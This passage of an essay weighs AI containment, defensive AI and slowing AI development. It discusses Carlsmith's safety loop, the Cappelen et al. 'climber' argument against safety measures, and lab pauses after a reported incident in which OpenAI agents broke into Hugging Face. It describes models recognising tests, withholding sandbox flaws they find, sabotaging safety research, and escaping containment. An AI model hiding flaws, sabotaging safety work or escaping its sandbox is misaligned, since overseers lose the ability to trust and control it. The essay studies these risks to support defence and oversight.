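The other option is to give the defender less power. If it protects only computers whose owners have given it permission, it is much less useful to a dictator. But it also can't remove the agent from the dentist's computer until someone reaches the dentist and gets permission.

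## Whether containment and beneficial AI need each other

A defending AI that can enter a computer only if the computer's owner permits it is itself contained. Containment and beneficial AI may therefore depend on each other.

### Boxes for testing AI, and AI for testing boxes

Before a hospital lets an AI defend its network, somebody has to test how it behaves, preferably where mistakes do little harm. Babcock and colleagues designed their containers for this kind of testing. A developer might first give the AI copies of old security records to analyse, then let it suggest repairs for an engineer to make, and later let it repair one unimportant server by itself. If the AI does badly at any stage, the damage is small and the developer can stop there.

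An AI's good behaviour in containment is imperfect evidence that it is safe, because models can sometimes recognize when they are being tested. But without containment, developers could collect such evidence only by taking the full risk from the start.

AI can also improve containment, because a capable model can search for ways out that engineers missed. Since its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI has been investing in automated tests in which its own models continuously probe its sandboxes and networks with simulated attacks. If a model finds a way out, engineers can close it before another agent uses it. Nvidia's September platform for monitoring and quarantining agents combines containment and beneficial AI in another way.

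Engineers also need to place some trust in the model that tests a box. If it finds ten flaws and reports only nine, they will think the box is much safer than before and won't know about the flaw it withheld. They could check its honesty by planting flaws. A model that hid one flaw in ten at random would have only a 12% chance of reporting all 20 planted flaws. A more capable model might recognize the planted flaws and report those, so it would also help to have people or a different model search the same box.

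Beneficial AI depends on containment more than containment depends on beneficial AI. An engineer can disconnect a computer without help from AI, but nobody can responsibly give a powerful new AI access to a hospital before testing it under some kind of containment. Containment will depend more on AI as models become better than engineers at finding flaws.

### Carlsmith's two loops

Joe Carlsmith's *AI for AI safety* develops this idea of mutual support into a strategy. He wants people to use AI labour to deal with the alignment problem, without waiting for human researchers to make a breakthrough first. He describes two feedback loops:

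- In the capability loop, more capable AI helps developers build still more capable AI.
- In the safety loop, people use AI that is safe enough to work with to improve safety, which lets them work safely with more capable AI.

The safety loop has to outpace the capability loop or restrain it. To outpace it, AI might do alignment research or secure the world's software against rogue systems. To restrain it, AI might forecast dangers, help rival countries negotiate a slowdown, or design ways to check that they comply.

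Suppose a developer's best model has a capability of 50, and the most capable model the developer could handle safely is at 100. If capability grows by 10% a month and the safe level by 5%, capability will overtake the safe level in about 15 months. If AI research assistants raise the growth of the safe level to 8%, this will take about 38 months. If the developer instead slows capability growth to 5%, capability will never reach the safe level.

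AI capability has more than one dimension, and developers differ in how much they can handle safely. One reader of Carlsmith's essay objected that humanity's survival depends on every developer's safe level, not just one's. Carlsmith replied that he had acknowledged this in an earlier essay and left it out for simplicity. The omission matters because a careful developer's safety loop may do nothing to restrain a careless developer.

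Another reader noticed that nearly all of Carlsmith's examples of how AI already helps with alignment are ways to limit what AI systems can do, such as monitoring a model's written reasoning and catching attempts to get around its safeguards. Carlsmith calls such limits "option control", which is close to containment. If the reader is right, AI currently helps with safety mostly by strengthening containment, and much less by improving other AIs' motives. Carlsmith's next essay, *Can we safely automate alignment research*, lists testing and improving option control among the jobs that automated researchers could do.

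### The window for useful help

Carlsmith hopes for a "sweet spot", a period in which AI is capable enough to improve safety radically but can't disempower humanity. Whether AI can disempower humanity depends partly on how people restrict it, so better containment extends this period. Developers may be able to use a model in a secure sandbox even if it would be too dangerous with free access to the internet. The model can then help to improve the sandbox. This is a strong reason to think that containment and beneficial AI need each other.

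But the window may not exist, because AI might become able to disempower humanity before, or just as, it becomes capable enough to help. Or the window might close within weeks because capability is growing so fast. AI may also learn to speed up capability research well before it can do good safety research, in which case the feedback loop in capability research would start first.

Even with a long window, people may fail to get useful work out of the AI. It might sabotage safety research while doing other work well. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, argue that the work could mislead people even without sabotage. An automated research programme has to estimate the overall likelihood that the next AI is secretly working against its developers. Bowkis and colleagues point out that this estimate depends on several tasks that have no clear standard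 of success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. Undetected errors in the results could convince people that a misaligned AI is safe.

Containment gives little protection against mistaken safety assessments, because a perfectly contained AI can still produce one. The harm comes later, when people rely on the assessment to release a different AI. Carlsmith is more hopeful about research that people can check by experiment, and thinks AI could do a great deal of it. Testing a sandbox is a good example because an agent either escapes or doesn't, although a failed attempt doesn't prove that escape is impossible.

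He also suggests that if people can hold back AI development for only a limited time, they might do best to use that time inside the window, when AI can help them most. But he warns that people who race ahead and promise to slow down at the last moment may not do it. Slowing down earlier might also give them useful practice.

Some people reject the strategy altogether. Carlsmith describes the leaders of MIRI as believing that AI will be too unsafe or unhelpful to solve alignment, so people need a long pause, which they should use to enhance human intelligence. Carlsmith answers that giving up on AI's help now would mean abandoning the most powerful tool available, though he also calls it the most dangerous. His case for trying is good, especially for work that people can check. It doesn't establish that the window will be long enough, and he doesn't claim that it does.

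### The doomed climber

A more radical objection is that safety measures of any kind could make things worse. In *AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?*, Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne imagine a climber who is certain to fall. She is four feet up and asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk would let her climb higher before she falls. It would be kinder to refuse, because she would then break a few bones instead of dying.

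Their argument about AI has four premises:

1. A safety failure will certainly occur.
2. The more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we should expect the world to be.
3. If people adopt safety measures, we should expect AI to be more powerful when it first fails.
4. People shouldn't do something if they expect it to make things worse.

The argument's conclusion is that people shouldn't adopt safety measures. Cappelen and colleagues use "failure" to mean something like an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths. They present the argument as a puzzle and ask anyone who dislikes the conclusion to pick a premise to reject.

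They don't object to ordinary precautions such as sterilizing surgical instruments, because a sterile scalpel doesn't become more dangerous over time. A sandbox around an AI agent is like sterilization if it only prevents accidents, but like chalk if the company gives the agent more access because the sandbox works. The comparison with chalk is plausible, since Anthropic did give Claude much more access as its safeguards improved.

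### Which premises containment can escape

A defender of containment can most easily reject the second premise, because containment limits the damage from a failure as well as postponing it. Suppose that an AI without safeguards would fail at power level 3 and do 3 units of damage, and that a box would postpone the failure until level 10. If the box only caused delay, the failure would do 10 units of damage. But if the box also prevented 90% of that damage, the failure would do 1 unit, which is less than the AI would have done without a box.

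This advantage disappears if developers trust the box too much. If they keep increasing the AI's power until the AI fails at level 40, the same box lets through 4 units of damage, more than if they had never built the box. So the defender needs either a box that improves along with the AI or developers who show some restraint.

Cappelen and colleagues classify containment as "mitigation", which reduces the harm from a failure. They doubt that mitigation can keep up, because causing damage takes much less precision than undoing it. For example, anyone can make a ripple in a pond with a stone, but cancelling the ripple is very hard. This is a better argument against repairing damage than against a box that prevents it from spreading. They concede that their argument is less clear for measures that do two jobs, such as handles fixed to a cliff, which make a climber less likely to fall and give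 her something to grab if she slips. A good sandbox is more like these handles than like a measure that does only one of the two jobs.

The first premise is also open to doubt. If the chance of disaster stayed at 1% a year, a disaster within 500 years would be almost certain. But if people could halve that chance every year, the total risk would never exceed 2%. Cappelen and colleagues reply that safety always depends on fallible people to write the rules and build the off switches, so its reliability can't improve forever. They are probably right, but a defender of containment would still consider it a great achievement to keep the risk low for a century.

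They also reply that a defending AI that is ahead on average could still lose if an attacker briefly overtakes it. If Superman and Lex Luthor are both growing stronger, for example, Luthor may briefly overtake Superman even if Superman usually has the advantage, and the later this happens, the more damage Luthor can do. Containment can help by limiting what the attacker can reach while the defender is behind, which is another reason to have both containment and defending AI.

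The third premise is harder to reject, because a container usually does postpone a serious failure. But it can also produce small failures early, while the AI is still weak, and people can learn from them. Cappelen and colleagues answer that if safety measures make one climb worse, they make every climb worse. That doesn't follow if the climber learns from her falls. Their stronger point is that people and organizations may learn too slowly. For example, OpenAI saw the first signs of trouble in May and still had the break-in in July.

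Their example of a terrorist shows a further weakness. He plans to destroy a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000, then a city of 400,000, and the police can save only the village. If they do, the first successful attack will kill 30,000 people instead of 2,000, yet saving the village is obviously right. The size of the first disaster is therefore a poor guide to the total harm. Cappelen and colleagues accept this for the terrorist but doubt that AI disasters would be so independent of each other, since a small early one might prompt people to prevent a larger one.

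Few people will want to reject the fourth premise. The argument is a good reason to be wary of safety measures that mainly make developers comfortable building something more dangerous, but it doesn't defeat the case for containment.

### Slowing down

The argument also depends on the climber continuing to climb. If she stopped at a height where a fall would only bruise her, the chalk would do no harm. Slowing AI development is therefore an alternative to both containment and defending AI, because a system that hasn't been built doesn't need to be contained or fought. Supporters often call this "pacing the frontier". AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines it as controlling when developers in a particular jurisdiction build AIs above a specified level of capability.

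Dario Amodei proposed a plan for pacing in September, when he made his forecast about a swarm of agents taking over the internet. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he sets out three steps:

1. AI companies give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, so that they can check whether the companies keep their safety promises.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the speed of progress, with help from governments where the law makes this difficult.
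3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, including ways to verify them.

Anthropic committed to the first step immediately. The plan would not stop progress or model training. Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, because studying alignment on the models of the time would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Researchers can learn much more from today's models, so he believes an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Carlsmith gives a similar reason for slowing down inside the window.

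In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei says that AI will probably be among the best defences against AI that other people build carelessly or use maliciously, so he doesn't treat pacing as a substitute for beneficial AI. He still rejects a complete halt, partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build advanced AI first. But he wants the law to prevent companies from training or deploying models above certain capability levels unless safety has improved to match, according to Ortutay's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026).

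### What the companies have paused

OpenAI slowed down first. Sam Altman said the Hugging Face incident had forced the company to pause its model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). OpenAI said in August that it had paused reinforcement learning, the stage that rewards a model for success, on its latest models intended for release. It used the time to strengthen its research systems and moved staff to security and alignment. Some work was resuming by late August, but its largest planned run was still on hold.

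On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as saying that no incident prompted the delay. Its main purposes are to protect the model's parameters from theft and to improve the model's alignment, so the company is using a slowdown to work on both containment and the model's motives. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the company may extend the delay if it isn't satisfied by January.

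Anthropic is delaying one training run. The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, estimates that this will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, says this estimate is probably slightly too low. The effect is small because Anthropic's other research continues, and better methods from that research can make up for much of the lost time.

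The estimate measures how much time the delay gives the world, not how much safety work gets done. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reports that Anthropic is moving more than 100 technical employees from developing capabilities to work such as alignment. Six weeks of work by 100 people is about 12 person-years. That could be valuable even if dangerous capabilities are delayed by only three days, though nobody yet knows what the work will achieve.

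Lifland is more enthusiastic about a waiting period between developing a model and using it to build better ones. Amodei suggests that the law should initially require 60 to 90 days. Lifland's group estimates that this would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version. If developers kept to that throughout the period of rapid progress, the estimated delays would be about two and four weeks, respectively. These estimates are medians from a forecasting model with wide uncertainty, but they suggest that slowing the use of AI to build better AI delays progress more than postponing a single model does.

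### Who would have to slow down

Amodei calls six weeks very substantial, because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But if a company two months ahead of its rivals stopped for six months, a rival would take the lead, and the world's most advanced AI would be delayed by only about two months. Each company may prefer that everyone slow down but fear slowing down alone, which is why Axios describes the situation as a prisoner's dilemma.

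Altman and Elon Musk both supported Amodei's September proposal, but the investor Chamath Palihapitiya, quoted in Berkowitz (2026), *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*, thought it would concentrate power in Anthropic. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that competition is dangerous but objects to letting AI companies regulate themselves, especially when the company making the proposal is winning. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) in September that temporary slowdowns were a good first step, but that pacing had to be predictable and verifiable across the industry. Within one country, laws that apply to every company would address most of these objections about who sets the pace.

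China is a harder problem. Amodei says American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, but he wants an extra year or two for alignment. The US could therefore use up its lead before gaining that time. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years, and wants the US to pause AI research as soon as possible and try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. He would have the US resume research only if that failed and China seemed determined to race, and then as slowly as possible without falling behind.

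Slowing AI development would not remove the need for containment or defensive AI. People would still have the open-weight models they had already downloaded, and companies would still have to contain their existing models. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* reports that Anthropic said in June that a pause would hold only if the leading companies joined and could credibly show that they had slowed. AI might help verify this, for example by helping engineers design monitoring for AI chips. Companies would also have to protect their models from theft during the pause, or a less careful developer could steal one and continue developing it.
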